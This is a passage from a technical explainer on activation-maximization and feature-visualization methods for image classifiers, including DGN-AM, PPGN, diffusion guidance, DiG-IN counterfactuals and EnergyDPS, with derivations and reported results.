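where the last term penalizes any gap between the two activations. Combining "brambling" with other classes gave about 30 different images, among them a red brambling, one underwater, one with a gazelle's horns and an apron with a brambling printed on it. According to the paper, all of them activate the "brambling" output. If so, the usual plumage and surroundings are not strictly necessary for a response, even though they appear in the ordinary visualization. The paper doesn't compare the activations with those of the ordinary images, so these details may still strengthen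 the response.

### Hidden units

Most of this evidence concerns class outputs, where the training photographs show roughly what the image should contain. A hidden unit has no label and no training photographs of its own, so Nguyen and colleagues could only compare its images with the results of other methods.

They first compared DGN-AM with an older method that uses hand-written penalties and starts from an average of real photographs. Across all the layers of CaffeNet, the two methods often showed the same feature for a given unit. DGN-AM produced more realistic colours and textures, except in the faces of people and animals, which came out poorly.

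The other comparison used a network trained to classify scenes. Zhou and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the tilted distribution) had covered small patches of photographs to find the regions that a unit responded to, then asked people to label what those regions had in common. DGN-AM images led to similar conclusions for units in the fifth layer. They also revealed that one unit that responds to television screens responds to people on television too. This agreement is useful evidence because covering patches changes only part of a photograph and uses no generator. It supports the general subject of a DGN-AM image, such as a lighthouse or a fountain, more than any particular detail.

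Another way to separate a hidden unit's contribution from the generator's is to use an untrained network. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and found units in its fifth layer that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. They ran a gradient-free search for images that activated these units, using the codes of an ImageNet-trained generator, and got face-like images. Because the units had learned nothing about photographs, a viewer could suspect that the faces came from the generator.

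Baek and colleagues therefore repeated the test with reverse correlation, using bright and dark blobs as the stimuli. This method uses no learned prior, and it also produced face-like arrangements. The agreement supports the coarse face layout in the generated images, but not finer details such as realistic skin, which the blobs do not show.

### Networks unlike CaffeNet

In DGN-AM, CaffeNet defines the codes, serves as the comparator in the generator's training, and, in the main experiments, is also the network under study. In that last case the search is easy. If the generator inverted fc6 perfectly, the image's fc6 features would equal the code, and the search would only have to find fc6 values that CaffeNet's last two layers turn into a high score. The inversion is far from perfect, however, with an error in fc6 features of 48% on the scale used above. Xiao and Kreiman similarly suggest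 that a unit's activation may depend almost linearly on codes of this kind, which would make the search easier.

The generator still worked well when the target network had been trained on different photographs. It was trained only on ImageNet but produced good images for an AlexNet trained on MIT Places, which has 2.5 million pictures in 205 scene categories, such as ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas. Xiao and Kreiman's later paper, *XDream* (2020), reports that a generator trained on scenes also reached similarly high activations in both object and scene classifiers.

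Changing the architecture reduced image quality more. Nguyen and colleagues applied the generator to the 22-layer GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet. Both were trained on ImageNet, but image quality tended to fall as the architecture became less like CaffeNet's, and ResNet differs from CaffeNet more than GoogLeNet does. Images for a video classifier of 101 human activities were decent but less sharp than those for scenes. That classifier was a heavily modified CaffeNet, and its videos of people also differ from ImageNet's photographs of objects, so either difference could be the cause.

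The loss of quality has at least two possible causes. The fc6 codes may suit CaffeNet's features better than ResNet's, or the gradient may deteriorate as it passes through so many layers. Xiao and Kreiman provide some evidence on this, because their search does not use gradients. With the same fc6 generator, they tested 100 units in each of four layers of five deep networks, two ResNets and three from the Inception family. In every layer except two early ones, the images they found typically excited units more than the best of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs did. The generator can therefore produce images that strongly activate units in very deep networks. They did not test whether those images look any better than the ones DGN-AM found for ResNet.

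The quality of DGN-AM images is a poor guide to the quality of a network. ResNet classifies photographs more accurately than GoogLeNet (93.3% against 88.9% top-five accuracy), but it gave worse images. Nguyen and colleagues warn in the 2019 survey that a prior may favour one target network over others, and that different architectures often need different search settings. Differences between two networks' images may therefore reflect how well each network suits the generator.

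Image quality is more informative when the architecture is held fixed. Nguyen and colleagues trained versions of CaffeNet on 10% and 25% of ImageNet until the networks classified every training photograph correctly. Their accuracy on new photographs was 20.2% and 31.5%, compared with 57.4% for the fully trained network. The generator produced recognizable images even for the weakest network. But the images for both were worse than those for the fully trained network, so the difference between a good classifier and a bad one was still visible.

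### Choosing settings for good pictures

Nguyen and colleagues considered interpretable images the true goal of activation maximization. They tried random combinations of the penalty weight, the number of iterations and the step size, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking images. They chose fc6 over the other layers in the same way.

Choosing settings by eye is reasonable if the aim is to get pictures that people can interpret, but it makes the researchers' taste part of the image prior. Like a penalty, it favours some images over others regardless of the unit. It also weakens any argument based on how realistic the images are. If many settings give high activations and people keep the ones that produce whole, well-lit objects, the final pictures will show such objects even for units that respond equally well to fragments. The results with altered photographs partly address this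 concern, since the search still produced scrambled and blurry images for units trained on them. But they do not rule out an effect of selection, or of the generator itself, on properties that make no difference to a unit's activation.

Nguyen and colleagues also report finding no link between how strongly an image activates its unit and how easily people can recognize what it shows. They give no figures, and raw activations are hard to compare between units because each unit has its own scale. But if the finding holds, activation can't replace human judgement in choosing the settings.

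Xiao and Kreiman give two examples from CaffeNet's output layer. The ImageNet photograph that activates the "goldfish" output most strongly has an activation of 40.55, while their search through the fc6 generator found an image with 72.42. For the "loudspeaker" output, the top photograph shows a loudspeaker, but the optimized image only has features reminiscent of one, not a realistic object.

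## Plug and Play Generative Networks: sampling with a learned prior over codes

DGN-AM's images of a class tend to share one composition, and Nguyen and colleagues noticed that they closely resemble the nine photographs that activate the class output most. Photographs picked at random from the same class vary much more. An earlier method, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), got more variety by starting from averages of different groups of training photographs, but its images were of lower quality. Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGN) keep the kind of generator that DGN-AM uses but change the search so that it moves through many good codes instead of stopping at one. A learned prior keeps those codes realistic.

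### Three terms in one update

Suppose we want varied images of a class c, such as cardoons. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given the class is

p(x|c) ∝ p(x) · p(c|x)

Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a *product of experts*, in which each factor measures how well the image meets one requirement, and a very low value for either is enough to rule the image out. A fooling image has a high p(c|x) but a p(x) close to zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the gradient has one term for realism and one for the class.

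Langevin sampling uses such a gradient to draw varied images instead of climbing to one peak. Each step moves a little way uphill and then adds random noise:

x_new = x + η · ∂log p(x)/∂x + √(2η) · n

Here η is the step size and n is Gaussian noise with variance 1. With this amount of noise, very small steps and a very long run, the search visits each region as often as its probability warrants. Larger steps introduce an error. The standard correction rejects some of the steps, but it requires the value of p(x), which nobody can compute for photographs. PPGN leaves out the correction and gives each term its own multiplier:

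x_new = x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + ε₃ · n

The ε₁ term moves the image towards a generic realistic image of any class. The ε₂ term moves it towards images that the classifier assigns to class c, and the ε₃ term adds noise for variety. Older methods correspond to particular settings of the three multipliers:

| Method | Search over | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | pixels | 0 | 1 | 0 |
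| Penalty on squared length | pixels | λ | 1 | 0 |
| DGN-AM | codes | λ | 1 | 0 |
| PPGN, final version | codes | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

Blurring and other hand-written priors also fit, as crude substitutes for the ε₁ term. None of the older methods in the table adds noise, so their outputs can vary only if the starting points differ.

The first two multipliers, ε₁ and ε₂, also determine the search's target distribution. Their terms add up to a step in the direction that increases p(x) · p(c|x)^(ε₂/ε₁) fastest. This is the tilted distribution with log p(c|x) as the activation and β = ε₂/ε₁. Bayes' rule corresponds to β = 1, and a larger β gives the classifier more weight.

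By Bayes' rule, the formula also means that the quantity to maximize for a class is the logarithm of its probability. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that maximizing the probability had given worse images than maximizing the raw score because the probability's gradient contains the probability as a factor. With 1,000 classes, that factor is around 0.001 at the start of a search, so the search makes little progress. Taking the logarithm removes the factor while still discouraging images that also suit other classes.

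### A denoiser in place of a density

The update needs the gradient of log p(x), not p(x) itself, and a *denoising autoencoder* can supply this gradient. This network receives a photograph with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and learns to return the original. R(y) now denotes its output for a noisy image y, rather than a penalty. If training minimizes the squared error, the best output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by how likely each one is. This average lies towards the region where photographs are more common, so the difference R(y) − y points towards higher probability.

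The exact relation takes two lines. The density of noisy images is p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²) dx, where N is the Gaussian noise centred on x. Differentiating the Gaussian brings down a factor of (x − y)/σ²:

∂p_σ(y)/∂y = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²) · (x − y)/σ² dx

Dividing both sides by p_σ(y) turns the integral into an average over the clean images that fit y, which is what R computes:

∂log p_σ(y)/∂y = (R(y) − y)/σ²

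Lai and colleagues present this as Tweedie's formula. It gives the gradient for noisy images, but PPGN needs the gradient for clean images. Alain and Bengio (2012) proved in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* that the two agree as σ shrinks to zero. For example, if each "image" is one number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the true gradient at y is −y. With σ² = 0.25, the best denoiser multiplies its input by 0.8, and the formula gives −0.8y. With σ² = 0.01, it gives −0.99y.

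Alain and Bengio found that a network trained with too much noise learns a blurred version of the density, while one trained with too little is not trained on inputs far from the data and can behave strangely there. A poorly trained network can also create false peaks that trap the search. Alain and Bengio also point out that R(y) − y need not be the gradient of any function, so following it may not increase any single objective.

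### Four versions of the prior

Nguyen and colleagues' first version, PPGN-x, uses a denoiser trained on images with noise of 25.6 pixel levels. It has no generator and searches over pixels. Its images grew blurrier as the search went on and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. Alain and Bengio's result would predict this blur for a denoiser trained with a lot of noise.

PPGN-h moves the search to the fc6 codes of a generator trained by Dosovitskiy and Brox's recipe. A separate denoiser learns which codes are realistic by compressing each code from 4,096 numbers to 500 and expanding it again. The search moved faster than in PPGN-x, but the images looked much like DGN-AM's and still lacked quality and variety. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the denoiser had modelled the codes poorly.

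In Joint PPGN-h, the generator becomes part of the denoiser. It turns the code z into an image G(z), and the encoder E (AlexNet up to fc6) turns that image back into a denoised code, E(G(z)). Nguyen and colleagues retrained the generator with noise added to the codes, the images and the features of AlexNet's fifth layer, and with an extra loss for errors in the recovered code. The search then moved substantially faster and gave better images than PPGN-x, PPGN-h or DGN-AM.

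Nguyen and colleagues next removed parts of this training to see which ones mattered. Without the adversarial loss, the images became blurrier. Matching features in the fifth layer worked better than matching them in fc6 or in both layers, and none of the noise settings they tried gave visibly better reconstructions. The best images came from a generator trained with no noise and without the extra loss on codes. With this version, Noiseless Joint PPGN-h, the sampler moves between images slightly more slowly than with the noisy joint version, but they used it for their main results.

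Its training procedure is essentially the original one, and DGN-AM already had both the generator and the encoder. The improvement therefore comes from one extra term in the search, ε₁ · (E(G(z)) − z), which pulls the code towards the one the encoder extracts from the generated image.

Training without noise weakens the theory, because the denoising formula doesn't cover an autoencoder trained that way. A perfect autoencoder would return every code unchanged, making the prior term zero everywhere. Nguyen and colleagues reply that their round trip still behaves like a denoiser, removing noise of up to 20% of the average fc6 activation. Alain and Bengio showed that an explicit penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input can replace the noise, but the noiseless generator had no such penalty. The prior term clearly helps the search, but it is only loosely an estimate of how probable a code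 is. It favours codes that change little in a round trip through these two networks, one of which is often the network under study.

### Sampling with almost no noise

The final multipliers are ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. Nguyen and colleagues say that they need some noise to make this "a proper sampling procedure", but that an infinitesimal amount gave better and more varied images.

A temperature, T, can express how far this is from Langevin sampling. *Measurement Score-Based Diffusion Model* (2025) writes the noise in each step as √(2ηT) · n. Setting T = 1 samples the intended distribution, and lower temperatures concentrate the search near its peaks. In PPGN-x, the prior term moves the image all the way to its denoised version, so η is σ². The noise has variance σ² instead of 2σ², so T is ½. For PPGN-h, Nguyen and colleagues scaled both ε₁ and ε₃ down to 10⁻⁵. The noise should shrink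 only with the square root of the step size, so this lowered T to 5 × 10⁻⁶. For the final version, with σ = 1 as in PPGN-h, the same calculation gives a T of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰.

Most of this noise probably has no effect in practice. Neural networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. An average fc6 activation is around 10 by Nguyen and colleagues' figures, and adding 10⁻¹⁷ to 10 at that precision leaves it unchanged. The noise could change only values extremely close to zero.

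The justification given in the paper's supplementary materials for separate multipliers is that stochastic gradient descent already adds noise. That argument comes from methods that estimate each gradient from a random batch of data. Here both networks are frozen and the update uses no random batches, so the source of such noise is unclear.

The prior term seems to keep the search moving. When Nguyen and colleagues set ε₁ to zero and kept the same tiny noise, the search stayed on one image of a planetarium. This may be because the gradient of log p(c|x) shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. At a probability of 0.97, the class's own score enters the gradient with a weight of only 0.03. The class term then barely moves the code, but the prior can make it drift until the classifier becomes less confident and the class term pushes it back. The shrinking gradient would also explain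 why PPGN images look less like a class's top photographs, since it does little to raise the activation any further.

Other researchers make similar compromises. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) also tunes the step size and the noise separately, and describes the result as an "efficient but biased sampler". Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, note that Langevin sampling at low temperature behaves like plain gradient descent. They generated realistic faces from random noise in 100 steps, but the result could depend heavily on where the run started. They therefore treat the procedure as a generator that turns starting noise into images, rather than as a sampler of the original distribution.

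PPGN is probably best understood in the same way. Each image is an example of something that activates the unit, which anyone can check by running the image through the network. But the proportions of different images are little evidence about the unit. Even correct noise would not guarantee the right proportions. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) showed this with two well-separated Gaussian blobs holding one fifth and four fifths of the probability. Ordinary Langevin sampling got the shares wrong even with exact gradients, because the gradient within either blob is the same whatever share that blob holds.

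### How strong the prior should be

Nguyen and colleagues also varied ε₁ while generating planetariums. At 10⁻⁵ the search moved from one planetarium to another, but at 10⁻¹ the prior outweighed the class term and the search moved among generic images. If we again take σ as 1, β falls from 100,000 to 10. Even a β of 10 gives the classifier more weight than Bayes' rule does, which suggests that the prior term is badly scaled as an estimate of log-probability.

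A strong prior can therefore replace the picture of a planetarium with something the generator and encoder handle more easily, rather than just clean it up. At intermediate settings the unit and the prior both shape the image, and a viewer who sees only one setting can't tell their contributions apart. Nguyen and colleagues chose 10⁻⁵ because it gave the best quality and variety for many classes, so the choice again depended partly on what looked good.

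### Comparison with real photographs

The supplementary materials compare PPGN with real ImageNet photographs and with AC-GAN, a generative adversarial network trained to produce images of a requested class. Accuracy is the share of images that a separate classifier, Google's Inception network, assigns to the intended class. Similarity measures how alike the images within a class are, so lower is better. The last column counts the classes whose images are more varied than ImageNet's least varied class.

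| Images | Size in pixels | Accuracy | Similarity | Varied classes, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 0.10 | 999 |
| PPGN | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 0.23 | 829 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 0.25 | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | not reported | 847 |

The accuracy is impressive because the search used AlexNet, and a different network still recognized most of the images. The variety is less impressive, since at the same image size PPGN has fewer varied classes than AC-GAN, and both fall well short of photographs. The table omits DGN-AM, so the evidence that PPGN fixed DGN-AM's lack of variety comes from looking at the images, where the difference is easy to see. PPGN's volcanoes include dormant and erupting ones, with smoke from white to fiery orange, under skies from midday blue to black.

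Successive images in a run also resemble each other. This correlation is strong enough that *Tight Bound of Incremental Cover Trees for Dynamic Diversification* (2018) used PPGN's volcano images to test an algorithm that selects a varied subset.

"Plug and play" means that one can replace the classifier without retraining the generator. With an image-captioning network in its place, PPGN could produce a red car or a blue car on request. It did badly with giraffes and people, which are not categories in the generator's training set. Although a learned prior makes fooling images rarer, some searches still returned unrecognizable images that the captioning network scored highly.

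### Unit 196

Variety is most useful for hidden units. Nguyen and colleagues applied PPGN to unit 196 in AlexNet's fifth layer, which *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* had identified as a face detector. To get a probability for a hidden unit, they compared its activation with the activations of all other channels at the same position in the image. Ten runs of 200 steps gave 2,000 images. They discarded images with a probability below 0.97 and picked 400 of the rest at random.

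The images included human faces from different angles, with and without hats, as well as dog faces and masks. Some showed houses whose windows resembled eye sockets, and one had something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch.

A single optimized image of a human face would not show whether the unit needs skin, hair or a mouth. The houses have none of these and still activate it, so none of them can be strictly necessary. This holds even if the generator invented the details of the houses, because the unit still responds to images that lack all three features. A better guess is that it responds to a pair of dark openings in the right arrangement.

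The reverse inference is much weaker. Even if every image contained eyes, the unit might not need them, just as the unit that responds only to stripes did not need the hooves in its images.

The houses may also be weak examples. A probability of 0.97 requires the unit's activation to exceed every other channel's by at least 3.5, but the activation needn't be high in absolute terms. The gallery has no activation values, so a viewer can't tell whether a house excites the unit as much as a face does. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2019), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, criticize PPGN for this lack of control over the activation, for being slow, and for producing too little variety.

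Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán instead choose a range of activations and look for images within it that differ as much as possible. They compare the images by a classifier's features because pixel differences proved too sensitive to small changes. For CaffeNet's "volcano" output, images in both the low and high ranges showed volcanoes, but those in the high range had more lava and smoke. They conclude that lava and smoke raise the activation. That is plausible, though the generator could also have added smoke wherever it added lava.

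### From one noise level to many

PPGN-x used a denoiser for only one noise level. Song and Ermon instead trained one network to estimate the denoising gradient at ten levels, from a standard deviation of 1 down to 0.01 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Their sampler starts from random noise and takes 100 Langevin steps at each level, beginning with the highest. The step size shrinks with the noise level, and the random noise added in each step is scaled to match the step size.

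High noise levels fill the empty regions between different kinds of image, so the network learns reliable directions there and the search can cross from one kind to another. Low levels then add detail. In the two-blob example, this schedule recovered the correct proportions of the two blobs. Song and Ermon got no reasonable images when they trained on real images with only the lowest noise level and used ordinary Langevin sampling.

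*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) places this work in the line of research from denoising autoencoders to diffusion models, which learn the same gradient across many noise levels. A diffusion model can supply PPGN's ε₁ term at every stage of generation, and adding the gradient of a unit's activation as the ε₂ term gives diffusion guidance.

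## Guiding a diffusion model with a unit's gradient

*Guidance* means adding the gradient of a unit's activation to a diffusion model's denoising steps, which play the part of PPGN's realism term.

Write a noisy image as

x_t = s·x₀ + σ·n

where x₀ is a clean image, n is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and s² + σ² = 1. Generation starts with s close to 0, where x_t is almost pure noise, and ends with s at 1. One guided step has four parts:

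1. The denoiser estimates the noise in x_t. Subtracting this estimate ε gives a predicted clean image, x̂₀ = (x_t − σ·ε)/s.
2. The network under study takes in x̂₀, which gives the unit's activation a(x̂₀).
3. Backpropagation through that network and then through the denoiser gives g = ∂a(x̂₀)/∂x_t, which records how the activation changes with each pixel of the noisy image.
4. The diffusion model takes its ordinary step to a slightly cleaner image, and the search adds a multiple of g.

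Completing the square shows why g is added, as it did for the shift in the stripe unit's mean. An ordinary step draws the next image from a Gaussian whose mean μ and covariance V come from the diffusion model. Guidance reweights this Gaussian by exp(βa). The activation is nearly linear over one short step, so the covariance stays the same and the mean moves from μ to μ + βVg. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) describes the version for class outputs, *classifier guidance*, which replaces βa with the logarithm of the class's probability.

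### Getting a usable gradient

Classifier guidance originally relied on a classifier trained on noisy images. An ordinary classifier has never received such images, so its gradient at x_t is little use. Retraining it on them would work for someone who only wants pictures of a class, but not for someone studying a particular unit, because the retrained network would have different units. This is why the second step above uses the predicted clean image, x̂₀. Early in the process x̂₀ is a blurry average of many possible images, but it isn't noisy.

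The gradients can still be poor. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes that predicting the clean image removes the mismatch but leaves the noise in the gradient. Augustin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a ladybug, which they tried to turn into a weevil by guiding a diffusion model with an ordinary vision transformer. The transformer gave the edited image a probability of 0.99 for "weevil" although the picture had hardly changed, so guidance had produced a fooling image despite the diffusion model.

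Their remedy adds a second classifier that is *adversarially robust*, meaning that it was trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the pixels. Such classifiers are less accurate, but their gradients point towards visible changes. Guidance uses the robust classifier's gradient if it lies within 30° of the gradient of the network under study. Otherwise it uses the closest direction that is within 30°. A small enough step in any direction less than 90° from the studied network's gradient still raises the target's score.

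This works well for classes, but it makes it harder to tell which network shaped the image. Two gradients in a high-dimensional space are often nearly perpendicular, in which case the combined direction is 0.87 parts the studied network's gradient and 0.5 parts the robust one's. If the denoiser removes most of the static in the first part, the visible change may come largely from the robust classifier. A hidden unit also has no obvious counterpart in a robust network, so it is unclear what the second gradient should be.

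A solution that needs more computation is to let the diffusion model finish the image, compute the activation on it, and backpropagate through the whole chain of denoising steps. The network under study then receives a finished picture instead of a blurry prediction. DiG-IN, described below, does this.

### Why guidance brings in correlated features

Since g passes through the denoiser, it isn't simply the pixel gradient of the unit. It is the pixel gradient multiplied by the matrix of derivatives of x̂₀ with respect to x_t. For a perfect denoiser, differentiating Tweedie's formula once more gives this matrix:

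∂x̂₀/∂x_t = (s/σ²) · C

where C is the covariance of all the clean images that could have produced x_t. Guidance therefore moves each feature in proportion to how it varies with the features that the unit responds to.

In the example with stripes and hooves, the stripe unit's own gradient is (1, 0), and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. When x_t is almost pure noise (s² = 0.01), guidance pushes the hooves 0.80 times as hard as the stripes. This ratio falls to 0.59 halfway through (s² = 0.5) and 0.02 near the end (s² = 0.99). So guidance adds hooves mostly in the early steps, when the layout of the image is not yet settled. In the late steps it follows the unit's own gradient almost exactly, although the ordinary denoising step still makes hooves more likely wherever there are stripes.

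In the ladybug experiments, Augustin and colleagues edit a photograph by adding noise only up to the halfway point of a 200-step process and denoising from there. They also penalize the distance from the original. They found that this combination gave sparse but meaningful changes. One explanation for starting halfway is that it skips the steps in which guidance changes correlated features most.

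### DiG-IN

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts. The model denoises a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference so that the image fits the prompt better. If the sampler adds no new randomness, the final image depends only on the starting noise and the numerical encodings of the two prompts.

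DiG-IN optimizes all of these by gradient ascent, with a separate copy of both encodings for each denoising step. Storing the intermediate results of 20 or more steps would take too much memory, so the method recomputes them during backpropagation. It measures the activation on 16 random crops of the image, each with a little noise added, and averages over them. Without this, the gradient for a photograph of a finch was noisy and not centred on the bird.

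The search adjusts far more numbers than DGN-AM, whose code has 4,096. In Stable Diffusion, each prompt encoding has about 59,000 numbers, so two encodings for each of 20 steps come to more than two million, compared with about 786,000 pixel values in the finished image. With this many variables, the images must stay realistic for other reasons, mainly the denoiser but also the short search, which takes 15 to 20 updates in the settings given for other tasks.

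To visualize a neuron in the last layer before a classifier's outputs, Augustin and colleagues start with a prompt. They choose it by having a vision-language model list the objects in the five training photographs that activate the neuron most. Stable Diffusion then generates eight images of each object, and the object whose images activate the neuron most on average becomes the prompt. Photographs and words therefore partly determine the general subject of the final image before the search begins.

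The details are better evidence about the neuron. Four neurons of one classifier all respond to some kind of water, and DiG-IN produced a different kind for each. Each neuron responded strongly to its own images but not to those made for the other three. The starting prompt for at least two of them was the same word, "water", and images from that prompt alone gave low activations. The optimized images activated the neurons more than even the best training photographs. So the differences between the kinds of water reflect the neurons, even if the water came from the prompt. Other neurons distinguished piles of reddish sand from larger chunks, or yellow leaves on the ground from green leaves on bushes.

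DiG-IN can also generate images that maximize the difference between two classifiers' outputs. Augustin and colleagues used it to compare CLIP, which matches an image against the text of each class name, with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. CLIP wrongly classified generated images of waffles without an iron as "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". To test whether real images produced the same errors, they searched a large collection of web images for similar pictures. They found the same errors, though few real images matched the pattern for "space bar" (a bar in outer space).

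Some faults in the images come from Stable Diffusion. Images for one neuron had the malformed hands and feet typical of the model. An attempt to turn a dog into a Clumber spaniel produced a person, because Stable Diffusion did not associate "Clumber" with a dog. The method could also miss a weakness in the classifier if Stable Diffusion lacks the relevant concept.

### The fiddler crab and the sand

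A newly generated image of a fiddler crab on a beach would be as ambiguous as the one of a lawn mower on grass. A *neuron counterfactual* instead starts from a real photograph and changes it to raise or lower one neuron's activation.

DiG-IN first finds starting noise and an empty-prompt encoding that make Stable Diffusion reproduce the photograph, given an automatic caption. A segmentation network marks the pixels of the crab with a mask M. The search then maximizes

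± a(x) − w · ‖M ⊙ (x − x_photo)‖²

with a plus sign to raise the activation and a minus sign to lower it. The symbol ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the penalty applies only to changes in the crab. The full method adds a similar penalty on the compressed image.

Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi had earlier labelled the chosen neuron *spurious* for the class "fiddler crab", meaning that it responds to something that merely accompanies the crab. Raising its activation added sand to the background, and lowering it removed the sand. The crab itself hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed sharply. Changing the activation of a neuron for the class "prairie chicken" had the same effect with dry grass.

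The two edited photographs have nearly the same crab but very different activations, so the background alone is enough to change the neuron's response. That change also affects the classifier's decision. An image generated from scratch can't provide this comparison. Lowering the activation is useful in its own right because it shows what has to disappear for the response to fall, whereas ordinary activation maximization shows only what can be present.

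One weakness is that the penalty prevents changes to the crab, so the background would have to change whichever neuron was the target. Augustin and colleagues therefore computed heat maps of the image regions responsible for each neuron's activation. Between 77% and 86% of the heat map lay outside the object for four neurons labelled spurious, compared with 31% to 50% for four labelled as responding to the object itself. The groups clearly differ, but the second group's figures are still high, which they attribute to the edits creating backgrounds that suit any neuron. A stronger test would be to repeat the edits without the mask and check whether the crab still stayed the same.

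The diffusion model can also change correlated content within the background. When it replaces sand, colour, brightness and texture may all change together, so a neuron that responds to pale, grainy surfaces could give the same pair of pictures. The caption may add to this problem because it describes the background, and mentioning sand would make sand easier for the search to vary. The counterfactual narrows the cause down to the background. Smaller edits, such as recolouring the sand or smoothing its texture, would be needed to narrow it further.

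An earlier pixel-based method reached higher activations with mostly artificial patterns, so sand may not be what excites the neuron most. Those patterns usually lowered the classifier's confidence in the class, while the added sand raised it. The sand is more informative about how the classifier will treat real photographs, though the neuron's response to the patterns is just as genuine.

### Graffiti and freight cars

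Guided edits had already served to confirm spurious features a year earlier. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the prediction of a class when the class object is absent. To find such features, they split each ImageNet class's score into a sum of contributions:

score(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

Each α is a direction in the last layer of a robust classifier, found by principal component analysis of one class's training photographs. One person inspected ten of these directions for each of the 1,000 classes, and a second person checked the ones the first had marked as spurious. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

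Each guided edit starts from an ordinary photograph and adds three gradients, each scaled to length 1, to every denoising step. The first raises the spurious contribution (weight 0.05), the second raises the class probability (weight 0.1), and the third keeps the image close to the original (weight 0.35). For "freight car", the edit added graffiti but no part of a freight car, and the classifier changed its prediction to "freight car" with high confidence. Similar edits added a water jet for "fireboat", a flag without its pole for "flagpole" and a label for "hard disc".

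The change in prediction is unsurprising, because one of the gradients directly optimizes for it. It is more informative that graffiti alone was enough, since the class gradient could also have added wheels or a wagon and had twice the weight of the graffiti gradient. DiG-IN later ran a cleaner version of the experiment that raised only the spurious contribution. It changed the surface of the water in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator until the classifier predicted "great white shark", although the fireboat and the alligator were still visible and nothing resembled a shark.

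Neuhaus and colleagues used real photographs as their main evidence. They sorted nine million photographs by the spurious contribution and collected 75 for each of 100 features, all showing the feature without the class object. They kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers misclassified, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common the error is. In a smaller check without this filter, they gathered ten photographs each of bird feeders without hummingbirds, canal-side buildings without gondolas, and American flags without flagpoles. The robust classifier assigned 6, 8 and 7 of these, respectively, to the missing object's class, and because the photographs were real, a diffusion model can't have caused these errors.

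### EnergyDPS

Zhou and colleagues designed EnergyDPS to produce many fresh images from the tilted distribution, in which natural images are reweighted by exp(βa). It starts from pure noise, x_N, and repeats two updates for i = N, N − 1, …, 1:

x̂₀ = (x_i + σ_i² · u(x_i)) / s_i

x_{i−1} = c_i · x_i + d_i · x̂₀ + fresh noise + ζ_i · β · ∂a(x̂₀)/∂x_i

Here u(x_i) is the diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which the log-probability of the noisy image rises fastest. The noise schedule fixes the weights c_i and d_i, and ζ_i is a step size. The diffusion model needs no retraining, and the function a can come from any unit with a gradient.

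EnergyDPS samples the tilted distribution only approximately. An exact sampler would replace βa(x̂₀) with

log of the average of exp(β · a(x₀))

taken over all clean images x₀ that could have produced x_i. EnergyDPS averages the images first and computes the activation afterwards. Suppose β is 1 and only two clean images are possible, equally likely, with activations of 10 and 0. The exact term is 9.3. But x̂₀ is a double exposure of the two images, which may barely activate the unit at all. The shortcut is exact for a linear unit and Gaussian images, and should be worst in the early steps, when very different images are still possible. A network could learn the exact term, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it would need new training for every unit and every β.

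In their experiments, they also turn guidance off at any step where the activation exceeds a preset cap. This amounts to replacing a with the smaller of a and the cap, so activations above the cap count the same as the cap itself. Samples may then gather around the cap, much as they gather just above a threshold in the method that EnergyDPS was meant to improve on.

### One hundred features of DINOv3

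The units in the main experiment were 100 randomly chosen, strongly activating features from an intermediate layer of DINOv3. These features came from a separate network trained to represent the layer's 768 channels using thousands of features, with only 64 active at any position. The diffusion model had been trained on ImageNet and took no prompts. Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO, which optimizes an image without a learned generator, and DiffExplainer, which searches over prompts. They tuned each method to activate each feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activate it most.

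Two automatic measures, QualiCLIP and NRQM, scored the quality of the images. Four people and two AI models saw four images at a time without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated, from 1 to 4, how clear the common feature was.

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
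| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Clarity, four people | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Variation between descriptions | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.251 |

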